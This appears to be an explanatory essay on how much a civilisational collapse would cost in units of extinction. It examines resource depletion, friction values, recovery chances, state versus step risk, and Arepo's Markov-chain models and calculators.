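A first successor civilisation could probably still dig enough coal from surface mines, but in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Lewis Dartnell expects it would struggle to get much oil. When he wrote about industrialising without coal, he was imagining a collapse a century or two from now, or survivors with no mine nearby. The value of f therefore depends partly on when the collapse happens.

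Burning the remaining coal would also heat the planet. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin suggests that humanity has used closer to 10% of its coal than 100%, but that burning another two or three times as much as it already has would cause serious trouble. A successor that industrialised on coal would have to switch to cleaner energy in time. Luisa Rodriguez expects old wind turbines and solar panels to help by providing examples to copy, but she agrees with Wiblin that it might take an enormous population to sustain the electronics in solar and nuclear power. She considers a coal-burning civilisation's failure to switch one of the most plausible routes to stagnation or repeated collapse.

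Charcoal might become less useful as civilisation recovers. Brazil already smelts much of its steel with charcoal. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farmland within a decade or two, so survivors would have plenty of wood at first. As their numbers grew, they would need the land for food again, as people did in Elizabethan England, where the rising price of wood helped to push them towards coal. The shortage would return just as the population approached industrial size, which favours Arepo's side of the argument with Dickens.

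Uranium, too, could matter more after recovery than during it. Robert Zubrin, a leading advocate of settling Mars, thinks a permanent base there would be almost impossible without nuclear technology. If earlier civilisations had used up the best uranium, their successors might be slower to settle other planets, which is the way to security in Arepo's models. However, ordinary reactors extract energy from only about 1% of the uranium mined. Most of the rest is in storage, and a civilisation with more advanced reactors could use it.

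Phosphorus is an element, so farming cannot destroy it, and no other element can replace it in living cells. But rivers and sewers carry it into lakes and oceans, where it is extremely hard to recover. The range in the table comes from an earlier post by Arepo. If each civilisation spent 100 to 200 years in its time of perils and used phosphate at today's rate, the supply would last for one to fourteen of them. Rodriguez expects the supply to be ample for several centuries. A successor civilisation with a tenth of today's population could also make it last much longer.

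A shortage can slow recovery without adding much to f, as with the sulphur used to make fertiliser. Farmers can spread crushed bones on their fields, but crops absorb the phosphorus better if the farmers first treat the bones with sulphuric acid. Miners have already taken most of the easily accessible volcanic sulphur. Survivors could get sulphur from pyrite instead, as Rodriguez notes, although the chemistry is harder. That would be a real obstacle for a village, but a society would solve the problem long before it could build nuclear weapons.

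The climate is the most worrying item in the table. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that even after 20°C of warming, people could live without air conditioning in many coastal areas and on some high ground. Arepo replies that it is hard to imagine people in such a world ever settling other stars. Both could be right, since humanity could survive the warming and still never leave the solar system. Soil is less of a concern, since a smaller population could farm the best land and leave the rest to recover.

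### Energy return and the values of f

The essay tries three values of f: 1.4, 4 and 16. Arepo says that they take rough inspiration from differences in energy return on investment, or EROI, which is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy people spend to get it. An oil well with an EROI of 20 delivers 20 barrels for every barrel's worth of energy that goes into drilling, pumping and refining. The share of energy left over for everything else is

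surplus = 1 − 1/EROI

An EROI of 20 leaves 95% of the energy for other purposes, an EROI of 10 leaves 90%, and an EROI of 5 leaves 80%. Below 5, this surplus falls quickly. Suppose that today's overall EROI is 20 and that progress is proportional to the surplus. The table gives the EROI at which a successor's energy supply would, by itself, produce each of Arepo's values.

| f | The world Arepo has in mind | EROI needed to produce it |
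|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | One main shortage, not too severe, with help from nuclear power, scrap or a thriftier economy | 3 |
| 4 | No great gains in efficiency, but some fossil fuel remains, nuclear power contributes, or industry moves to sunny regions | 1.3 |
| 16 | Mostly solar power without efficiency gains, or several serious shortages that multiply one another | 1.06 |

At an EROI of 1.06, people would spend almost all their energy on getting more energy. Most published estimates for modern wind and solar power are well above 3. A later civilisation's first solar panels would be worse than today's, but a low energy return by itself is a poor reason to expect a friction of 4, let alone 16.

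The calculation overstates the case for solar power in one respect, because it ignores how long a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. For a panel with an EROI of 10 that lasts 30 years, this takes three years. A civilisation that wanted to expand its solar capacity by 10% a year would therefore have to put about 30% of its energy output into the expansion. If it could spare only 10%, its capacity would grow by about 3% a year. With coal mines that took four months to produce the energy used to build them, it would need only about 3% of its output to grow by 10% a year. Low energy returns would therefore slow a civilisation most when it was trying to grow quickly.

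Arepo's larger values assume that several problems multiply one another. Expensive energy might double the time to security, and shortages of fertiliser, rare minerals and good farmland might each double it again, giving a friction of 16. But this requires each problem to double the cost of everything. If each doubled the cost of a different quarter of the economy, the total cost would only double, and the friction would be about 2. The true value is probably between 2 and 16, since expensive energy raises the price of almost everything, while a shortage of copper affects some industries far more than others.

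### How long scrap would last

Metals differ from fuels because they still exist after people have used them. If recycling loses a fraction l of the metal each time, the share left after n reuses is

share remaining = (1 − l)^n

If 5% of the metal is lost each time it is reused, about half is left after 13 reuses (0.95¹³ = 0.51) and about a quarter after 26 (0.95²⁶ = 0.26). Arepo supposes that a civilisation dependent on scrap would recycle its metal about once a decade. At that rate, slightly more than half of the original stock would remain after 130 years, although Arepo concludes that most of it would be gone by then.

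The loss could be larger. Arepo cites a 2015 report in which about 8% of the material entering a steel furnace did not come out as steel. At that rate, only a third would be left after 13 reuses. A 2004 report put losses at 9% to 50%, depending on the alloy. But much of the lost metal ends up in slag, the stony waste from furnaces, and people can recover some of it, though this takes more energy. How quickly metal is lost also depends on how long each piece stays in use. If that were typically 30 years, 13 reuses would take almost four centuries.

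The number of survivors makes an even bigger difference. If 1% of today's population survived and could reach all of today's metal, each person would have about 100 times as much metal as people do now. After 26 reuses, with 5% lost each time, they would still have about 26 times as much if their numbers had not grown. Population growth would use up this advantage, but scrap could easily supply the early stages of recovery.

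Corrosion might be a greater threat than recycling, because it also affects metal that nobody is using. Arepo estimates that much of the world's refined metal could turn into thinly spread particles within about 500 years, but acknowledges that good data are hard to find. The figure comes from Alan Weisman's book *The World Without Us*, but the passage Arepo quotes describes aluminium dishwasher parts and stainless steel pans that are still solid after 500 years. Rodriguez thinks some iron and steel objects would last for thousands of years. Thin steel corrodes much sooner, and a car left outdoors can be barely recognisable within decades.

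Iron is also the metal successors would have least reason to worry about, because it is very common in the Earth's crust and rusted iron is chemically similar to iron ore, which is largely iron oxide. Rarer metals are a greater concern, especially where manufacturers use them in tiny amounts. A copper roof would be an excellent source of copper, but collecting the traces of rare metals in a billion buried telephones would be very laborious.

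### What a successor would inherit

Carl Shulman has argued that most resources are easier to reach in ruined cities than they were in the ground. Aluminium is a particularly good example, because extracting it from ore takes a great deal of electricity, while melting down scrap takes about a twentieth of the energy. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin makes a similar point about the steel and aluminium in buildings, and Rodriguez agrees. Removing these metals might be difficult, but so was mining ore.

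Arepo replies that a mine has one practical advantage over a ruin: all the ore comes from one place. Miners can build a railway to the mine and use it for decades, while scrap collectors might have to roam for hundreds of miles. This argument fits scattered farm machinery and sunken ships, but it is less convincing for a large city, where millions of tonnes of metal lie within a few miles, often beside a port.

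Shulman also expects a successor civilisation to have better crops and livestock. Breeders have improved them for centuries and are still making progress, which suggests that earlier farmers fell far short of what was possible. Where fossil fuels were expensive, he thinks people could turn to water power, plant fuels and greater efficiency. A critic replied that dams work only in certain places, that large electricity grids need a lot of coordination, and that plant fuels hold too little energy to run trains or aircraft easily. Efficiency can also require more advanced technology. A compact fluorescent bulb uses less power than an incandescent one but is much harder to make.

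Knowledge may be the most valuable thing a later civilisation inherits. The first accurate metal screw thread took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but Rodriguez points out that survivors could salvage a good one and use it to cut more. Whole societies can also copy quickly. In the nineteenth century, Japan sent scouts to Europe to study its industries and bring machines home to take apart, and it modernised extremely fast. But survivors of a collapse would have only manuals and ruins to learn from, without the working factories that Japan's scouts could observe.

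Written knowledge can also disappear. Wiblin says in the interview that in wet climates people have to recopy books often, so when copying is expensive they keep only the most important ones. Printing would make it much cheaper to keep the rest. Advanced electronics, such as a laptop in a dry basement, might still be recognisable after hundreds of years, but nobody could make more without a huge industrial base. Without maintenance, wind turbines and solar panels would probably stop being useful within a couple of generations, although they would still show what was possible.

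In an earlier post, Arepo allows that the memory of a disaster could make people so cautious about dangerous technology that the first few successors would have better prospects than today's civilisation. Most of that benefit would come from a lower yearly risk, r, but the same caution could raise f if people also held back useful technology. Rodriguez doubts that such restraint would be strong or universal. When countries banned lasers that blind people permanently, others developed lasers that blind them temporarily.

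### Whether f could be below 1

Arepo accepts that inherited scrap and knowledge would help, but expects the effect to be small. Both decay, so most would be gone if recovery took more than a few centuries or a second collapse followed the first. Arepo also argues that a one-off benefit cannot make up for difficulties that keep growing with each civilisation.

Suppose that scarcity alone would double the time to security, and that the inheritance would triple the speed of progress if a successor could use it immediately. Suppose also that the extra speed halves for every 200 years that recovery takes. After t years,

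f = 2 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5^(t/200))

If recovery takes 100 years, f is 0.83 and the successor progresses faster than today's civilisation. At 200 years f is 1, and at 1,000 years it is about 1.9. Rodriguez guesses that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in a pessimistic case. On these assumptions, the first successor could progress faster than today's civilisation only if recovery went well.

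She thinks leftover goods would probably outweigh the shortage of natural resources. She estimates that together they would multiply the speed of reindustrialisation by 0.5 to 1.5. If the same range held after recovery, f would be between about 0.7 and 2. Surviving books would lower f further. But the leftovers would probably be less useful in the later stages, when people needed large amounts of energy and rare materials.

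Inherited knowledge can speed up only the progress that an earlier civilisation has already made. Today's civilisation has been in its time of perils for about 80 years and, on Arepo's middle estimate, has another 75 to go. A successor with good records might get through the first part in 40 years, since it would already know how to build a reactor or a space rocket, but it would have to work out the second part for itself. If the second part still took 75 years, the total would be 115 years and f would be 0.74. If scarcity doubled the second part to 150 years, the total would be 190 years and f would be 1.2. This supports Arepo's suggestion that friction would appear mainly once the old information ran out. It also means that a later collapse would leave more useful knowledge but fewer resources.

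A very long gap between civilisations would bring some benefits. Arepo suggests in an earlier post that a civilisation starting after 10,000 years could be better off than one starting after 500, because forests would have regrown and the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air. If Dartnell is right, forests would regrow much sooner than that. But the extreme warming that Rodriguez fears could last more than 10,000 years. Nearly all paper and much of the scrap would be gone by then, while new coal and oil would take many millions of years to form. The worst time to start again might be after several centuries, when most of what the earlier civilisation left behind had decayed but the planet was still hot.

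For the first successor, a friction between about 0.7 and 4 seems reasonable. A value of 16 would need several severe problems at once, such as extreme warming, a long gap and few usable records.

It is harder to say whether friction would keep multiplying. Each civilisation would leave ruins and books that its successors could use. Some losses, such as the depletion of accessible coal, can also happen only once. A civilisation that ran on sunlight, iron and aluminium might leave its successor little worse off than itself, in which case f would fall towards 1 after the first few collapses. Arepo's constant f fits phosphorus and the rarer metals better, because each civilisation would scatter them further.

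## Calculating the cost of a collapse

Since the kth civilisation needs N × f^(k − 1) years to reach security, its chance of getting there without a collapse is

s_k = (1 − r)^(N × f^(k − 1))

This is the central formula of *Fruit picking as an existential risk*. Today's civilisation has a head start, because 80 of its N years are already behind it:

s₁ = (1 − r)^(N − 80)

Suppose N is 120 years, r is 0.1% and f is 4. Today's civilisation has 40 years to go and a 96% chance of success. The second civilisation would need 480 years and have a 62% chance. The third would need 1,920 years and have a 15% chance.

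### Arepo's tables

Arepo calculates the second civilisation's prospects for frictions of 1.4 (the square root of 2, rounded), 4 and 16. Some of the results, recomputed, are below.

| Annual collapse risk | N in years | Today's civilisation | Second, f = 1.4 | Second, f = 4 | Second, f = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 120 | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 155 | 93% | 80% | 54% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 360 | 76% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
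| 0.3% | 120 | 89% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 0.3% | 155 | 80% | 52% | 16% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.3% | 360 | 43% | 22% | 1% | Below 0.1% |
| 1.6% | 120 | 52% | 6% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

The essay's headline result comes from the top row. With a friction of 16, a collapse would cut the chance of success from 96% to 15%, so its cost is

(96 − 15) ÷ 96 ≈ 0.84 extinctions

Using unrounded percentages gives 0.85. Arepo describes the risk and the length of time in this example as optimistic and only the friction as high. Arepo expects humanity to have at most one more realistic chance if there is less friction but slightly more risk. For example, if r is 0.3%, N is 155 and f is 4, the second civilisation has a 16% chance and the third has less than one chance in a thousand.

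The published tables contain a few slips. For today's civilisation, with a risk of 0.3% and an N of 120, Arepo gives 87%, but the formula gives 89%. Arepo also says that a friction of 1.4 would put a fourfold burden on the fourth civilisation and a sixteenfold burden on the fifth. The burden would reach those levels at the fifth and ninth civilisations, since 1.414⁴ is 4 and 1.414⁸ is 16. The first slip hardly matters, but the others make modest friction look much more damaging than it is. With the risk and length in the top row, the fifth civilisation would have a 62% chance of success, not 15%.

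Even without friction (f = 1), a collapse would have a cost, because the second civilisation would have to live through all 120 years, while today's has only 40 left. At a risk of 0.1% a year, that difference alone makes a collapse cost 0.08 extinctions. At 1.6% a year, it makes a collapse cost 0.72 extinctions, and a friction of 1.4 raises this only to 0.88. If the yearly risk is very high, losing the 80-year head start matters more than losing easy resources.

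### Allowing for later attempts

The tables compare only two attempts, but if the second civilisation collapsed, a third or later one might succeed. The tables also assume that survivors are certain to recover. The following extension of the formula, which is new here and not from Arepo's essay, allows for further attempts and for the chance that survivors never recover.

Let V_k be the chance that humanity eventually succeeds, starting from the kth civilisation's time of perils. That civilisation might succeed directly, with probability s_k. If it collapses, humanity recovers with probability q and then has the next civilisation's prospects. So

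V_k = s_k + (1 − s_k) × q × V_(k+1)

Extinction today would remove V₁. A collapse today would leave humanity with q × V₂, the chance of recovering multiplied by the prospects after recovery. The cost of a collapse in units of extinction is therefore

cost = 1 − (q × V₂) ÷ V₁

The calculation is short when friction is high. Suppose that r is 0.1%, N is 120, f is 16 and q is 0.9. The third civilisation would need over 30,000 years and has practically no chance, so V₂ is just the second civilisation's own 14.7%. Today's civilisation has a 96.1% chance of succeeding directly and a 3.9% chance of collapsing, after which humanity has a 0.9 × 14.7% chance. V₁ is therefore 96.6%, and

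cost = 1 − (0.9 × 0.147) ÷ 0.966 = 0.86

With low friction, many later civilisations have a real chance, so the calculation has to start with one so late that its chance is negligible and work backwards. The next table shows this calculation for N = 120.

| Annual collapse risk | Friction | Single attempts | Repeated attempts, q = 1 | Repeated attempts, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.11 |
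| 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.0006 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.3% | 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.3% | 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.3% | 4 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 1.6% | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 1.6% | 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Later attempts make the most difference when both risk and friction are low. With a risk of 0.1% and a friction of 1.4, the second, third and fourth civilisations have an 84%, 79% and 71% chance of avoiding collapse. The chance that all three would collapse is about 1%, and more civilisations could follow. If recovery were certain, the cost of a collapse would fall from 0.12 extinctions to less than 0.001.

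If risk and friction are both low, almost the whole cost comes from q, the chance that humanity recovers. When q is 0.9, the cost is 0.11, slightly more than the 10% chance that humanity never recovers. Across the range suggested earlier for q, the cost runs from 0.035 when q is 0.97 to 0.28 when q is 0.75. In this case, the people who studied only recovery left out very little of the cost.

With a friction of 16, varying q over the same range changes the cost only from 0.85 to 0.89, because even survivors who recover would probably fail. Allowing for later attempts does not meaningfully reduce the cost either, since no civilisation after the second has a realistic chance.

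The remaining cases depend mainly on r × N × f, which is roughly the expected number of collapses during the next time of perils. With a yearly risk of 0.1% and a friction of 1.4, it is 0.17, so the second civilisation would probably get through. With a risk of 0.3% and a friction of 4, it is 1.44, so the second civilisation probably would not. Tripling the yearly risk therefore lowers the second civilisation's chances about as much as tripling the friction. This is why, with a friction of 4, a collapse is as bad as 0.39 extinctions at a risk of 0.1% and 0.76 at a risk of 0.3%.

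In the 0.76 case, allowing for later attempts makes a collapse slightly worse, because it improves humanity's prospects before a collapse more than its prospects afterwards. The successor to today's civilisation has a 24% chance of success, while the civilisation after that has almost none.

### If friction stops growing

The most important assumption in these results may be that friction keeps multiplying, although some losses, such as that of accessible coal, can happen only once. If later civilisations all need four times as long as the first, their chances are poor but do not keep getting worse, so together they are still worth a good deal. With q at 0.9, the cost of a collapse then falls from 0.39 to 0.15 extinctions at a risk of 0.1%, and from 0.76 to 0.29 at a risk of 0.3%. If they all need sixteen times as long, the cost at the lower risk is 0.42, about half of what it is when sixteenfold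 friction keeps multiplying.

Recovery could also become harder each time, which would raise the cost of a collapse. Rodriguez, for example, is confident about the resources for one recovery but not for many. With a risk of 0.1%, a friction of 1.4 and a 90% chance of recovery, a collapse would cost 0.23 extinctions instead of 0.11 if humanity could recover only once.

Someone unsure of the friction should average humanity's prospects over its possible values, as with an uncertain yearly risk. Suppose the risk is 0.1% and q is 0.9, and the friction has a 60% chance of being 1.4, a 30% chance of being 4 and a 10% chance of being 16. On average, q × V₂ is then 0.72 and V₁ is 0.99, so a collapse is 0.27 times as bad as extinction. The 10% chance that the friction is 16 accounts for over a quarter of that loss.

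The earlier evidence suggested a yearly risk between 0.015% and 0.25%, with a middle estimate of 0.1%, and a friction of at most about 4 for the first successor. If q is 0.9 and N is 120, the cost of a collapse is between about 0.1 and 0.4 extinctions at the middle risk, and could reach 0.7 at the highest. A longer time of perils raises the cost. If N is 360, the cost is 0.73 extinctions at a risk of 0.1% and a friction of 4.

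### Whether danger depends on time or on progress

All of these results assume that a civilisation faces the same danger each year, however slowly it is progressing. Suppose instead that the danger comes from progress itself, because each new technology has some chance of causing a collapse. A civilisation with a friction of f makes only 1/f as much progress each year, so its yearly risk is r/f. It runs that risk for N × f years, which gives it a chance of success of

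(1 − r/f)^(N × f) ≈ e^(−rN)

Friction now cancels out of the chance of success. With a risk of 0.1%, an N of 120 and a friction of 16, the second civilisation would face a yearly risk of 0.00625% for 1,920 years. Its chance of success would be 89%, compared with 15% in Arepo's table. With q at 0.9, the cost of a collapse would fall from 0.86 extinctions to 0.11.

This is again the difference between state risks and step risks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that slower research adds state risk because more time passes at each level of capability, while step risk depends on how far research goes, not how fast.

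Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, analyse both cases. (Thorstad's doubts about Aschenbrenner's growth model concerned an earlier draft of this paper.) They start with a state risk. If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, A, then the total danger of passing through a range of levels is

total risk = ∫ (yearly risk at A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

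Halving the speed doubles the time spent at every level and so doubles the total. Friction works the same way in Arepo's formula. Arepo illustrates this with a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again. Arepo argues that if this happened often enough, a catastrophe would presumably become inevitable.

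They then let the yearly risk also depend on the speed of progress, in proportion to speed raised to a power ζ. Slowing progress by a factor of f then multiplies the total risk by f^(1 − ζ), if safety policy stays the same. When ζ is 0, the total risk rises by the full factor f, as Arepo assumes. When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk. When ζ is above 1, slower progress is safer, perhaps because people have time to notice one problem before they create the next. Slowing progress by a factor of 16 when ζ is one half has the same effect on the total risk as slowing it by a factor of 4 when ζ is 0.

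Most of the risk of collapse looks more like state risk. A nuclear war could be fought this year with existing arsenals, without any new invention, and once people can engineer a dangerous pathogen, someone might do so in any later year. Advanced AI is a better candidate for a step risk, but it adds relatively little to r. Arepo's assumption therefore fits the risk of collapse better than it would fit existential risk as a whole.

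Some of the risk of collapse is probably step risk, which comes from new inventions. If a share p of today's risk is state risk and the rest is step risk, the second civilisation's total risk rises by a factor of pf + (1 − p), not f. Suppose that the shares are equal and q is 0.9. With a friction of 16 and a yearly risk of 0.1%, the cost of a collapse falls from 0.86 extinctions to 0.67. With a friction of 4 and a yearly risk of 0.3%, it falls from 0.76 to 0.58. Friction loses much of its effect only if step risk makes up most of the total.

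Scarcity could also change the yearly risk directly. One commenter on Arepo's essay suggested that a society with few non-renewable resources would have to live more sustainably, and might become more careful in other ways. The commenter also pointed out that nuclear weapons left over from an earlier civilisation could make its successor less safe from the start. Arepo replied that the factors can initially be treated as independent, and that anyone considering a particular action can estimate its effect on each of them.

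The model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner includes one mechanism that favours slow progress and another that favours fast progress. If safety measures improve over time regardless of technology, slower progress gives them time to catch up. In one of their examples, catastrophe is certain unless technology grows slowly enough. But richer societies spend more on safety. A civilisation that had to spend most of its effort on energy and food might have little to spare for monitoring diseases or securing its weapons, in which case friction would raise r as well as N.

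In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that once any risky technology exists, the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high. A successor civilisation that grew more slowly than that rate would face more total danger. But the safest rate might be below today's, in which case slightly slower growth would reduce the danger.

### Arepo's earlier models

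Arepo calls the formula a heavy simplification of models from an earlier series of posts. Those models are Markov chains. A Markov chain consists of a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to every other. What happens next depends only on the present state and not on how the system got there. Arepo's models have these states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left, and there is no way back |
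| Preindustrial | Technology has fallen to what people had before the industrial revolution |
| Industrial | Industry exists, but not the technology to bring down civilisation |
| Time of perils | Civilisation can cause its own collapse and has no independent settlements |
| Multiplanetary | At least two settlements could survive alone, and some disasters could not strike both |
| Interstellar | Settlements exist around at least two stars, which counts as long-run success |

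An earlier version also had a survival state for the first years after a disaster. Arepo dropped it because Rodriguez had concluded that humanity would almost certainly survive those years.

The chance of success from any state is the average of the chances from the states that could come next, weighted by the probability of moving to each. Writing this out for every state gives a set of equations to solve together. The calculation of repeated attempts above is a small Markov chain of this kind, with each civilisation's time of perils as a separate state.

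The simplest of the three models is the cyclical model, in which the probabilities stay the same however many times civilisation has collapsed. It shows that one recovery is not enough, since a rebuilt civilisation can collapse again. But it does not account for depletion, and it corresponds to a friction of 1 in the formula for repeated attempts. A later version treats today's time of perils separately from future ones, which can then be more dangerous on average.

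The decay model also includes the number of past collapses, so the probabilities can change with each one. They might worsen smoothly or change suddenly. For instance, the first successor civilisation might find enough coal but leave too little for the second, and phosphate might run out a civilisation or two later. One simple version of the model uses a constant friction.

The perils-focused model divides the time of perils into what Arepo calls progress years. A civilisation in its 70th progress year has the technology that 70 years of uninterrupted progress would produce, even if it took 78 years to get there because of wars and recessions. Each progress year has its own annual risk, so the risk can rise or fall as technology advances. A civilisation faces that risk in every calendar year it spends in the progress year, so slow progress still adds danger. Like the simple formula, this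 model therefore treats risk as state risk.

Dividing up the years also makes it possible to price disasters far smaller than a collapse. Arepo supposes that the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2% and that an economic depression sets technology back by ten years. The ten extra years add about 2 percentage points to the chance of a collapse. If a collapse would reduce the chance of success by 20%, the depression costs

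0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 extinctions

An economic depression would then be as bad in the long run as a 1 in 250 chance of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the probability of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%, a relative gain of about 1%. This effect is larger than Arepo's because every catastrophe in their model is final, even though they start with a yearly risk of only 0.1%.

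The model also tracks the number of settlements once civilisation has spread beyond the Earth. A civilisation with ten planets seems safer than one with two, though Arepo suspects that most of the benefit would come from the first three to five.

### What the calculators give

Arepo built two calculators from these models. The simple one is a web page based on the cyclical model, with separate entries for present and future times of perils. The full one is a computer program that covers the other two models and takes about 65 inputs, most of which determine how each probability changes as technology advances.

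In an early example that Arepo warns against taking too seriously, the simple calculator gives today's civilisation a 52% chance of success. Falling to a preindustrial state would lower that chance to 23%, a loss 56% as large as the loss from extinction. Falling to an industrial state would lower it to 27%, a loss 48% as large as that from extinction. Reaching a multiplanetary state would raise it to 78%, a gain half as large as the loss from extinction.

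The example also gives a 28% chance of success from a future time of perils. A preindustrial civilisation has to reach a time of perils before it can succeed, so its chance of reaching one must be its 23% chance of success divided by 28%, or about 82%. The larger loss comes after recovery, when the chance of success is only about half of today's. This fits Arepo's claim that recovery is the smaller part of the problem, but it fits because Arepo chose inputs that made future times of perils more dangerous.

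The full calculator's results depend heavily on who chooses the inputs. Arepo ran it with a pessimistic and an optimistic set of values, and considers the pessimistic set closer to the truth. A third set came from David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters.

| Calculator and inputs | Success now | Success after a fall to a preindustrial state | Cost of that fall | Cost of a fall to an industrial state |
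|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Arepo's example | 52% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Full, Arepo's pessimistic values | 38% | 22% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Full, Arepo's optimistic values | 70% | 59% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Full, Denkenberger's values | 62% | 45% | 0.27 | 0.09 |

All of these costs are well below the essay's 0.84. On the optimistic values, the cost of falling to a preindustrial state is eight times that of falling to an early industrial one. The simple formula cannot show this difference because it includes only one kind of collapse.

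Arepo also used the full calculator to estimate the harm from smaller events. A non-nuclear war between great powers, treated as a setback to technology, is equivalent to about 0.02 extinctions on the pessimistic values and 0.0015 on the optimistic ones. The Covid pandemic is equivalent to about 0.003 extinctions on the pessimistic values. Arepo calls these estimates very naive, and they share the weakness of the depression example, which is the assumption that lost years of progress simply mean more years of danger.

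### Limited by time or by attempts

The decay model raises the question of what would eventually stop humanity from trying again. In *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, Arepo puts the Earth's remaining habitable time at about 600 million years. If time were the only limit and each cycle of collapse and recovery took 10,000 years, humanity could make 60,000 attempts.

With high friction, humanity runs out of worthwhile attempts long before it runs out of time. At a yearly risk of 0.1% and an N of 120, every civilisation up to the ninth has at least a 10% chance of success if friction is 1.4. Only the first three have that chance if friction is 4, and only the first two if it is 16. Failed recoveries also limit the number of attempts. If q is always 0.9, humanity recovers an average of nine times before a recovery fails, even without friction.

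When only a few attempts at civilisation are possible, the long-run harm of a collapse depends mainly on how many attempts remain and how good each one is. A faster recovery helps little, because the wait between civilisations is not the main problem. A nuclear war that destroyed useful materials could therefore be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people but left the materials for later civilisations.

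If humanity had hundreds of attempts but expected to need most of them, small, lasting harms would matter more. Arepo's examples include new diseases that never go away, toxic metals that build up in ecosystems, and debris in orbit. A harm that lowered each attempt's chance of success by a few tenths of a percentage point could greatly reduce the chance that any of them succeeded.

### Limits of the models

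Arepo admits that the inputs are guesses, but argues that people already rely on similar guesses without writing them down. Someone who works only on preventing extinction, for example, is implicitly assuming something about how much long-run harm a collapse would do. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to trust any one answer.

The models also take little account of history. The decay model counts past collapses but ignores how long each civilisation lasted, although a longer one would have used up more resources and perhaps left more knowledge behind. It also ignores the length of the gap between civilisations, which could determine whether the scrap metal survivors find is still usable or has rusted away. A society that had lost most of its industry but could still launch old missiles does not fit neatly into any of the states.

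Some of the states are hard to define. A settlement that could last a few years without supplies might be able to repopulate the Earth after a nuclear winter, even though it could not survive alone for ever. A very good bunker might do the same. The models require a sharp line between the time of perils and the multiplanetary state, but in reality safety would probably increase gradually.

They are weakest on causes that do not grow with technology. A global totalitarian government might outlast many changes in technology, and AI might either destroy humanity or make it permanently safe soon after it arrives. Because AI does not pose the same danger year after year, Arepo had planned to give it its own set of states. He left them out of the first release.

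The full calculator's results can also depend on technical choices that have little evidence behind them, such as how often civilisation is assumed to suffer small setbacks compared with large ones. Arepo offers one assumption that seems too optimistic, one that seems too pessimistic and the average of the two, and says the choice can make a profound difference. Testing the results thoroughly would require thousands of runs with varied inputs, which is impractical because each run takes several minutes or longer.

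In a comment on the calculators, Grilo doubted that repeated collapses matter, arguing that if one catastrophe is astronomically unlikely, two are too unlikely to consider. The cost of a collapse in units of extinction measures the damage if one happens, so it does not depend on how likely the first collapse is. But if collapses are as rare as he believes, any civilisation that recovers will almost certainly succeed, and the cost falls to about 1 − q. He and Arepo therefore disagree mainly about r and q, which no choice of model can settle.

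## How assumptions about value change the comparison

The calculations so far treat every success as equally valuable and every other outcome as worthless. To relax these assumptions, the unit of extinction has to compare expected values in place of probabilities:

cost = (value before − value after the collapse) ÷ (value before − value after extinction)

The value after extinction no longer has to be zero. Some changes to the assumptions raise the cost of a collapse relative to extinction, and others lower it.

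### A long future on Earth

*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four kinds of path that civilisation might take: staying much as it is, suffering one or more catastrophes, changing fundamentally through new technology, or expanding into space. In Arepo's models, only expansion to other stars counts as success.

If a long future on Earth is also worth a lot, a collapse is much less bad than extinction, because survivors who never reach the stars still have that future. In the case with a yearly risk of 0.1%, a friction of 16 and a 90% chance of recovery, a collapse lowers the chance of success from 96.6% to 13.2%. Suppose the survivors have a 5% chance of dying out early, and that people who neither die out nor reach the stars live on Earth for as long as it stays habitable.

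| Value of an Earth-bound future, as a share of an interstellar one | Cost of a collapse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

The first row applies to anyone who values outcomes by the number of lives, since Bostrom's figures were 10¹⁶ lives on Earth and at least 10³² across the universe. If each tenfold increase in lives instead adds the same amount of value, 10¹⁶ lives are worth half as much as 10³², and the cost is 0.45. The last row applies to anyone who cares only that humanity continues.

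The table gives all Earth-bound futures the same value, which may overstate the value of the survivors' future. An advanced civilisation that stayed on Earth might be worth half as much as an interstellar one, while a future of farming and repeated collapse might be worth a tenth. Most survivors in this example would face farming and repeated collapse, so the cost would be close to 0.78. Baum and colleagues also think civilisation is unlikely to stay as it is into the distant future, so a collapse cannot simply be compared with today's world continuing for ever.

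### Another intelligent species

If another species evolved after human extinction and built its own civilisation, extinction would lose less than Arepo assumes. Let C be the cost of a collapse as calculated before, and let y be the value expected after extinction, as a share of humanity's present prospects. The cost becomes

C ÷ (1 − y)

A successor species therefore makes a collapse look worse relative to extinction. (The formula exaggerates the increase if survivors who failed to rebuild would die out soon enough to give the next species its chance.)

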